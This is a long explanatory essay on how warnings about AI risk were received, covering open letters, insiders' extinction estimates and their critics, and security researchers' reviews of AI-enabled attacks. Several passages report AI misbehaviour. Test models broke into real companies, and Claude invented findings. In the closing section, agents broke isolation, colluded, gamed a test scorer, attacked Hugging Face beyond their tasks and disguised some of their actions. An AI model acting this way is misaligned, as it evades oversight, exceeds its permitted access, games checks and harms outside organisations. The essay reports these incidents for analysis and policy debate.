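The letters of 2025 again made demands. In September more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They cited engineered pandemics and mass unemployment but did not specify the lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged the call a step towards consensus but unlikely to change policy, mainly because the United States government opposed such agreements. An earlier statement, which many of the same people had signed, was more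 specific and proposed bans on AI systems that copy themselves, seek power, launch cyberattacks autonomously or deliberately underperform in tests.

The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, with a much more varied group of supporters. CyberScoop lists the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt alongside Hinton and Bengio. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds six former members of the US Congress, three members of the European Parliament, and Prince Harry. An actor's signature is more relevant to this statement than to most, because the signatories wanted any ban to last until there was strong public support for lifting it, but it isn't evidence of whether superintelligence is dangerous.

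The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement demanding a ban, though they had signed an earlier one that asked nothing of them. Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic did sign it, even though their employers would be among the first the ban affected. The signatures alone don't show whether the executives were protecting their businesses or believed in the risk but considered a ban the wrong way to deal with it.

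Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, defended it against the charge that it was a moratorium. He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures before anyone builds a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction. The condition of "broad scientific consensus" complicates this defence, because prominent researchers have disagreed about the danger for years and the statement doesn't specify who would decide when they had agreed. A ban with that condition therefore looks permanent to someone who thinks the risk is small.

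"Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed at its launch in July 2026, avoided this objection by requesting tools for slowing down and leaving the decision for later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted the option, with support from a third party, if the time came. Supporters and opponents of a pause could both endorse this request, which made it easier to accept but harder to evaluate.

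SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that earlier in the month, before the employees' letter appeared, economists had called for stronger regulation and Hassabis had proposed a standards body for AI. Days before the letter, Nvidia and other large technology firms had urged American policymakers not to ban open-source models. The firms were not replying to the employees, but their appeal raises a practical problem for the employees, because an agreement among a few laboratories does little to control the pace of AI development if other developers can download a powerful model and improve it. Kapoor and Narayanan made much the same point about containment in 2023.

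### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). It differs from the earlier letters in starting from incidents that had already happened. The scientists allow two readings of these. The break-ins may show that developers cannot yet make models behave predictably, or they may show an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice. The signatories think both problems need work, and they make three recommendations:

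1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them securely, and at first should keep them disconnected from the internet by default. Security specialists call this airgapping.
2. Governments and experts should help to set up an international body that develops standards for safely giving such models more access, and that keeps a record of containment failures.
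3. Organisations should have to report security incidents that involve such failures to this body, which should eventually make them public.

News reports made the proposal sound stronger than it was. The headline of Riehl's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) implies a body with powers to regulate, but the letter does not propose that the body license models or fine companies. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the scientists think voluntary commitments by industry are not enough. The three recommendations do not mention voluntary commitments, although mandatory reporting would go beyond such commitments.

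David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, which published Riehl's article, that he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to people in both the AI and security communities. The signatories come from both, and include the cryptographer Dan Boneh of Stanford University, the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University and Ron Deibert, whose Citizen Lab investigates digital surveillance. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, known for her work on bias in AI, also signed. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* names Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute. When dpa-AFX published *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, 463 people from 34 countries had signed, including Russell.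 By 19 October there were 499 signatures.

The recommendations fit the incidents well. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek report, describes how Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies. A partner's test environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake, a problem that airgapping directly addresses. Two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, which suggests that many victims would never find out unless developers had to report such cases.

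Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. That view is partly compatible with the letter, because the signatories describe a lapse in standard practice as one way to see the incidents and never mention extinction. LeCun could accept all three recommendations and keep his view of existential risk. The remaining dispute is over the other reading, that models with badly aligned goals will keep finding ways around good engineering.

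Others doubt that a new body is needed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters shortly before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. By contrast, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" with a wider remit than the scientists proposed, covering the testing and release of models as well as incident reports.

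The letter's weakest part is its scope. It does not specify how skilled at hacking a model must be to count as "cyber-capable", and most leading models can now find some flaws in software. A company can airgap a model during testing by keeping it on an isolated network, but an assistant that books flights or answers email is useless without a connection. Applying the default strictly to deployed products would amount to withdrawing them until the new body had agreed on its standards.

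### Which objections did the later letters answer?

| Objection in 2023 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Scientists' letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong harm | Not answered | Partly: the preamble includes lost work and freedom | Not answered | Partly: it concerns harm that has occurred, but only in security |
| Wrong remedy | Avoided, by proposing none | Not answered: a ban goes further than a pause | Partly: tools, with no pause | Largely: specific measures that fit the incidents |
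| Wrong messenger | Made worse by the executives' signatures | Largely: no heads of leading AI companies | Not answered: the signatories work for the companies | Largely: mostly academics from many countries |
| Weak evidence | Not answered: it gives none | Not answered in the text | Partly: it relies on what companies report about their own research | Largely, for past incidents |

The objection about messengers can work both for and against university scientists, who are more independent than company employees but depend on what the companies disclose. The public incident reports demanded in the October letter would reduce that dependence and give critics such as Bender and Hanna some of the evidence they complained of lacking.

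The scientists had better evidence and made a narrower claim. Their prediction that future incidents will be "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure is still a judgement, but a more modest one than a forecast about human survival.

None of the four later letters takes up the main demands in the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply, which were that companies disclose their training data, pay and treat workers fairly, and answer for the harm their products do. Testing a model behind an airgap protects outside companies but doesn't help workers who label its training data for $2 an hour.

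## How did researchers receive warnings from individual insiders?

When one person gives a warning, readers can ask what she has seen at work, what she lost by speaking out, and who gains from what she says. They can ask less about an open letter with thousands of signatures. Many recent warnings by individuals came from people who build or test advanced AI, and researchers disagree about how much weight that experience deserves.

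### What does inside experience add?

Staff at AI companies work with unreleased models and can see how quickly research is moving. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave an example in an interview that Mills (2026) published as *Scoop*. He said that models now recognise when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Anyone with access to the same models could check that claim. His fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is harder to check, because the outcome also depends on how governments and the public would respond, and people learn little about that from training models.

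Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, similarly objects that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they expect the catastrophe to begin, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Someone who expects an engineered epidemic, for example, needs to know how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen.

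Even with full access to the records of an event, people can interpret it in different ways. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic described its models' break-ins at real companies more as operational failures than as alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, the company emphasised the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

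A second objection is that AI companies attract people who already believe in very powerful AI. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon chose Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers fear extinction, and a company is joined by 45 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Half the company's researchers then fear extinction before any of them has seen an unreleased model, so a survey of its staff would mostly reflect whom it hired.

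Changes of mind are harder to explain by professional interest. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was then joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, which gave him a professional interest in the problem. But he had already worked on AI safety for a decade, so the new job does not explain why he became more worried.

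Geoffrey Hinton's authority comes from his deep understanding of neural networks rather than from a current job inside an AI company. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, so he had been outside the company for three years when he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Other people with a deep understanding of neural networks disagree with him. LeCun, for example, thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown.

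Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects to how journalists treat insiders' authority. The BBC interviewer answered Hinton's estimate with only a stunned "Wow", and coverage of Coxon generally assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender complained in the same month about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists give people in the industry credulous attention whether they are enthusiastic or afraid, but ignore critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". This criticism of the coverage is fair, but it doesn't show whether the insiders are right.

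### Coxon and the colleagues who spoke after him

Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI. He did not report any hidden wrongdoing, although the headline on Mills's interview calls him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in future. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly therefore rests on his view of the race, which outsiders can assess without secret documents.

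Several colleagues replied within two days, and Zeteo collected their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he did not know what probability to give literal extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways in which AI could go badly.

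Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* connects his departure with the company's position on "killer drones". If that was his reason for leaving, his departure shows how strongly he felt about autonomous weapons but gives little support to his testimony about extinction.

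News reports soon combined these statements. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes to an Anthropic "whistleblower" a forecast of more than 10 per cent by 2030. The forecast appears to combine Hubinger's probability, which covered a decade, with the deadline in Coxon's thread. This makes it considerably more alarming than Hubinger's, because the same probability now applies to less than half the time.

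Marcus separated Coxon's observations from his predictions. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found Coxon's thread a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on dangerous thinking at two leading companies. This distinction seems right, because four months at Anthropic and a longer period at OpenAI are enough to learn how colleagues talk about risk, even if they may not prepare someone to forecast.

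### If they believe it, why do they build it?

Many readers doubted the insiders' sincerity because so many insiders continue to build AI. Coxon answered this in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish translation. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understand them well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take.

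The answer is in tension with his best-known sentence, that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". If many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the danger, the sentence is too broad, though it may describe Anthropic and safety teams elsewhere fairly well.

Down To Earth gives two reasons besides the race why developers stay. Some think the benefits of AI outweigh the danger, and some think people can learn to make dangerous AI safe only by building it first, much as engineers cannot fully test a spacecraft on the ground. A sincere person could stay for any of these reasons, but they are also convenient for someone with a good salary, so staying is weak evidence for or against a developer's belief in the danger.

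Insiders disagree about the race too. Coxon was hopeful about agreements between American companies but did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. He wrote that preventing one might take costly steps, such as temporarily pausing improvements in models' capabilities (also reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies overstate the extent to which the race is purely a coordination problem, because they could stop unilaterally.

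### The Palisade interviews

Irving made that remark in connection with a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems. After Coxon resigned, Palisade published interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the series and how Palisade chose the interviewees.

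Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, expected that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

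Although they shared a fear, they also made opposite decisions about their jobs, apparently because they differed on where they could do the most good. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person in the series from Anthropic, had left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

The sample cannot show how common such views are. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to take part mostly had something they wanted to say, and that safety staff are over-represented. It recorded 22 interviews and had published only 12 when Smartmania reported on the series. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The AI Impacts survey, with its median of 10 per cent, is a better guide to opinion in the field, despite its low response rate.

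The interviews are more useful for understanding the speakers' reasons, which viewers can compare and question, than for finding remedies. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* observes that the speakers describe the danger well but do not agree on a solution, and that the term "AI safety" covers both people who want to stop development and people who only want to proceed more carefully.

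### Where do the percentages come from?

Hubinger's post gave a figure for the chance of extinction without a calculation. Nobody can check that figure against past outcomes, the way they could check a weather forecaster's 10 per cent chance of rain by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of the pause letter, have made this point for years. A July 2024 essay they list in *At a glance* argues that such probabilities are "too unreliable to inform policy" and, in its subtitle, that forecasters launder speculation through "pseudo-quantification", making a guess look like a measurement by giving it a number. If so, working at an AI company helps a forecaster only if it supplies evidence or a model that others lack. Access to a new system may improve a forecast of what the next one can do, but forecasting human extinction requires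 much more than that.

The insiders' estimates support this criticism. Irving's is about five times the minimum that Nanda gave, although both have inside knowledge of Google DeepMind. In his November letter, Nikola Jurkovic of METR put the risk to humanity at 50 per cent by 2030, while Hubinger gave more than 10 per cent over a much longer period. Some of the difference may come from how each person defines disaster. Still, if insiders shared decisive private evidence, their estimates should be closer together.

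Sebastian Benthall, who writes on his own site, thinks the claims are too vague to evaluate. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula for risk:

R = H × E × V

In the risk formula, H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what it puts at risk, and V is how vulnerable that is to the hazard. For extinction, E could include every human life until the Sun burns out. But "AI" is too imprecise to serve as H, and Benthall asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction, a phrase he takes from Samuel Marks. If a forecaster named a particular hazard, such as an engineered pathogen, biologists could examine it. The formula does not show that the risk is small.

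The philosopher Carissa Véliz of the University of Oxford told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She cites nine forecasters who gave a 30.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, and a larger study that gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. She concludes from this 80-fold difference that "we are clueless". The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the first group considered a less extreme outcome over an extra hundred years. Véliz also suspects the lower figures are closer to the truth, so she evidently thinks some guesses are better than others.

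In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups were roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. The sceptics were therefore far from confident that AI would turn out well, and much of the disagreement was about how soon the harm would come and how extreme it would be.

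### The replies to the sceptics

People who issue warnings have answered some of the stronger sceptical claims. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called it "completely baseless" to claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030. She argued that such predictions assume machines will build better machines, but nobody can specify the operations this would require, because anyone who could would already have built the smarter machine.

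Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument "proves too much". He likens it to a passage in which the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb suggests that nobody could predict the wheel without knowing how to make one. By that standard, no one could expect any invention before it existed. Yet engineers in the 1960s could reasonably expect much smaller computers without knowing how to make a modern chip. AI developers also train models without specifying the operations inside them, which further weakens Hattiangadi's premise. Her doubt about the date still stands, because an invention that is possible may be decades away.

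The blogger Scott Alexander had a similar exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker in October 2026. Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will continue to improve and eventually surpass people. His argument supports the expectation that models will become more intelligent, but it doesn't establish a year or a probability for extinction. Alexander also called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

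Narayanan's position is milder than his criticism of probabilities may suggest. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, from July 2026, he calls existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" and says he is glad people study them. He expects AI to transform society over decades, because many bottlenecks separate a more capable model from a changed economy. Company insiders have little special knowledge of those bottlenecks. His argument works better for jobs than for attacks, because a hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need the company to adopt them first.

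### Insiders who are not alarmed by extinction

If building AI makes a person's warning more credible, it should also make their reassurance more credible. The Washington State broadcaster TVW reports that LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will control what information people receive. In the same programme, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, said that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely and that building it with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Scher's argument concerns systems that do not exist yet. LeCun's experience of building today's systems is limited evidence about them, as is any insider's, whether it is used to support a warning or a reassurance.

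Heidy Khlaaf, formerly of OpenAI, also rejects the emphasis on extinction. She was one of the experts WIRED questioned for an article in November 2026. According to Mediafax's summary, most of them thought that protective measures were not keeping pace with AI, but they worried about different things. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, warned that tools for planning experiments could reduce the time and expertise needed to develop dangerous pathogens. Guerra has the specialist knowledge that Marcus finds missing in many insiders, and she described a specific route to harm without relying on a probability of extinction. John DeNero, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a generation of pupils might fail to master basic academic skills.

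Yoshua Bengio, also on the panel, described both the contest between the United States and China and the competition between companies as struggles for dominance. He and LeCun disagree sharply about AI takeover, but both fear that AI will concentrate power. Bengio wants to slow development of the most advanced systems so that society can prepare.

### Does the marketing explanation fit?

Many critics suspect that warnings of extinction are advertising, because they make AI products seem very powerful. Benthall notes that the September warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public, although he accepts that the same fears motivated many of the companies' founders long before. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack also help explain the timing, since Coxon told WIRED that they had helped prompt him to speak, according to Hall.

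If the warnings were marketing, the people issuing them would probably have a stake in the product and avoid criticising the company or asking for measures that would reduce its sales. The known cases fit this pattern to varying degrees.

| Person | What they gave up or kept | Fit with marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Left Google | Poor: no longer had a Google job to protect |
| Coxon | Gave up unvested Anthropic shares; kept OpenAI shares | Poor: accused both companies and suggested a pause |
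| Hubinger | Kept his job at Anthropic | Poor: said his company lacked a plan |
| Nanda | Kept his job at Google DeepMind | Uncertain: has an interest, but calls the risk unacceptably high |
| Jurkovic | No sacrifice reported | Poor: METR tests models and does not sell them |
| Amodei and Altman | Kept their companies and positions | Better: both have much to gain, though they asked for slower development |

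Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent higher chance of survival, and that the fear was not marketing. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once Anthropic's share sale brought in billions. The question is fair, because Thomas risked no money by making an offer that nobody could accept. Coxon did lose shares, which is better evidence of sincere fear than Thomas's promise.

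Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings would be a massive failure as marketing, because they encouraged politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed growth to justify their valuations. The article doubts that marketing was the motive, but not out of sympathy with the forecasts, since it calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable". It also points out that individuals can benefit even when companies lose, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. That is a reason for some caution about Coxon, though those rewards were uncertain when he gave up his shares.

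Véliz allows that marketing may be part of the motive for some people, which is more plausible than a single explanation for everyone. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of what she says because the laboratory pays her. Admitting this does not remove the conflict of interest, but outside researchers with access to the same models could test her claims about them. Bender's complaint would still apply if every insider were sincere, because a frightened employee can make a product sound powerful without meaning to sell it.

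## How did security researchers judge warnings about AI-enabled attacks?

People have suspected AI companies of using warnings as advertising since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2. Warnings about AI-enabled attacks are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because intrusions leave traces and researchers can test what a model can do. Security specialists have therefore tended to ask companies for evidence of intrusions and for test results, and have often complained when companies did not supply them.

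### Warnings from 2018 and 2019

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered how people might use AI to harm others within about five years. The 26 co-authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then both at OpenAI, and researchers from the security company Endgame. The paper divided the dangers into threats to digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security (surveillance and targeted propaganda).

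Much of Brundage and colleagues' argument concerned the labour that an attack requires. A criminal could send one crude email to a million people, or study one victim and write a message she would believe, but had no time to do that for a million people. If AI does the studying and writing, the criminal can send a million convincing messages. The researchers expected that reducing the labour would lead to more attackers and more victims. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, and they acknowledged many disagreements among themselves.

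They also considered only people or organisations that intend to undermine someone's security. They left out accidents, competition between developers, and threats that might result from mass unemployment, though they called the indirect threats real and urgent. This limit was sensible in 2018, but it excludes an AI agent that attacks a company without anyone's instructions.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 a year later, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company released only a much smaller version because it feared malicious uses of the full model, such as fake news and impersonation. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reports that AI researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt that stirred up fear and held back useful research.

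Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, was puzzled by OpenAI's decision to withhold its model. OpenAI had applied standard tools to a large new dataset, and he thought any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have produced the same advance within a month or two. Withholding the model would achieve something only if OpenAI had something other laboratories lacked. He thought machine-written text could do harm, having trained a network in 2015 to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, but he objected to withholding the model and to the publicity.

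Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that rebuilding GPT-2 would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. That would stop a small research group but not a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign, which he considered the most likely misuse. Withholding the model would give people time to prepare, but it would also keep the tool from those who might build defences with it. Howard, who had helped to develop the techniques behind such models, said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

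Security researchers at Endgame were more sympathetic. Their post *Why we release our security research*, now on the website of Elastic, which absorbed Endgame, describes how they publish their own tools that could help attackers, always with advice on defence. They considered GPT-2 different because a software company can repair a flaw in its program, but nobody can patch the human perception that deceptive text exploits. They accepted that states could rebuild the model, but saw no reason to give it to every unskilled troublemaker.

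OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then two master's students at Brown University had published a replica, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported "minimal evidence of misuse" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They had monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse, and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no malicious code and little skill. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so the warning had apparently led some people to consider misusing the model.

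This outcome supports the critics who thought the immediate danger was small. It is weaker evidence about governments and skilled criminals because, as Solaiman and colleagues pointed out, they do not plan in public forums. The same researchers also predicted that an easy-to-use text-generation service would eventually let unskilled people misuse such models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since found that AI-assisted scams are well documented.

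*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) contains a reply to Lipton's point that others would soon build the same model. If every laboratory reasons that a rival will publish anyway, all of them publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

### An espionage campaign with few published traces

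In November 2025 Anthropic described an actual attack in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

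That percentage measures effort and doesn't show who made the decisions. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, but the person decided whether the attack should go ahead. People also chose the targets and approved what to steal. The campaign was therefore clearly misuse, although it needed far fewer human working hours than a human team would have.

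Several security specialists did not trust Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces of an intruder that other organisations can look for in their own systems, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group wanted to see logs, PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he also refused to believe that attackers could get a model to do things it won't do for anyone else. Others questioned Anthropic's motive. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun told a US senator that the senator was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established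 companies, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Beaumont's complaint is the hardest to answer. Without traces of the attacks, a company that the group attacked using another provider's AI could not recognise the same intruders, and no outsider could confirm the campaign. Anthropic explained what puzzled Tentler by saying that the operators had deceived the model about who they were and what the work was for. That is plausible, but only the logs would confirm it.

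The two sides differed less over what the AI could do. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports the sceptics' view that agents could not yet complete multi-step attacks without human help, and that the hackers had used familiar tools. Anthropic agreed that the tools were mostly standard open-source software. It also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's warning also had some independent support. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a publicly available version of ChatGPT.

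### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step test

The next dispute, for which there was better evidence, was over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and suggested that it was too dangerous for public release. The company instead set up Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. *That Mythos moment*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that opinions differed on how dangerous the model was and that governments wanted somebody other than Anthropic to assess it.

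Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model had completed an expert-level task of this kind before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at that level.

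The harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting to complete takeover, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute gave each model network access and told it to attack. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

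| Model | Company network, 32 steps | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the doubling between April and May could be partly luck. No earlier model had completed the industrial simulation, which is further evidence of real progress.

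The simulated networks also had no defenders or defensive software, which real networks often have, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacks began from inside the network. If a security team had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the intruder would go undetected throughout only about 19 per cent of the time, and a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to about 12 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and a model might learn to avoid detection, but success rates on undefended networks don't show how often attacks would succeed on defended ones.

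The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, although the institute had not tested it on any. The institute has since begun building simulations with active defences.

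It also used a separate set of hacking tasks to estimate how quickly models were improving. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates for the newest models depend heavily on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the models nearly always completed these, so the set can no longer be used to measure their limits.

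The case for restricting Mythos Preview was stronger than the case for withholding GPT-2, because a government body had measured a dangerous ability that OpenAI in 2019 could only anticipate. The flaws Mythos Preview finds are also mostly in software, which companies can repair if they have time. But GPT-5.5 matched the April result within about a month, so Lipton's point about rivals still applied. Restricting one company's model could delay wide access to such abilities but not prevent it. The value of a short delay depends on how many flaws defenders repair in the meantime, which the institute's tests did not measure.

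### Attacks that nobody ordered

In both the espionage campaign and the institute's tests, people had told the AI to attack. The experts in the Delphi study were also thinking of human attackers when they ranked weapons and cyberattacks as their top concerns. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been told to attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of those agents joined the attack.

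Unintended faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents began looking for a general way to pass, and within hours they could produce the required answers without solving the tasks. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined it even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks, although at least one declined. In about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, always on a small scale.

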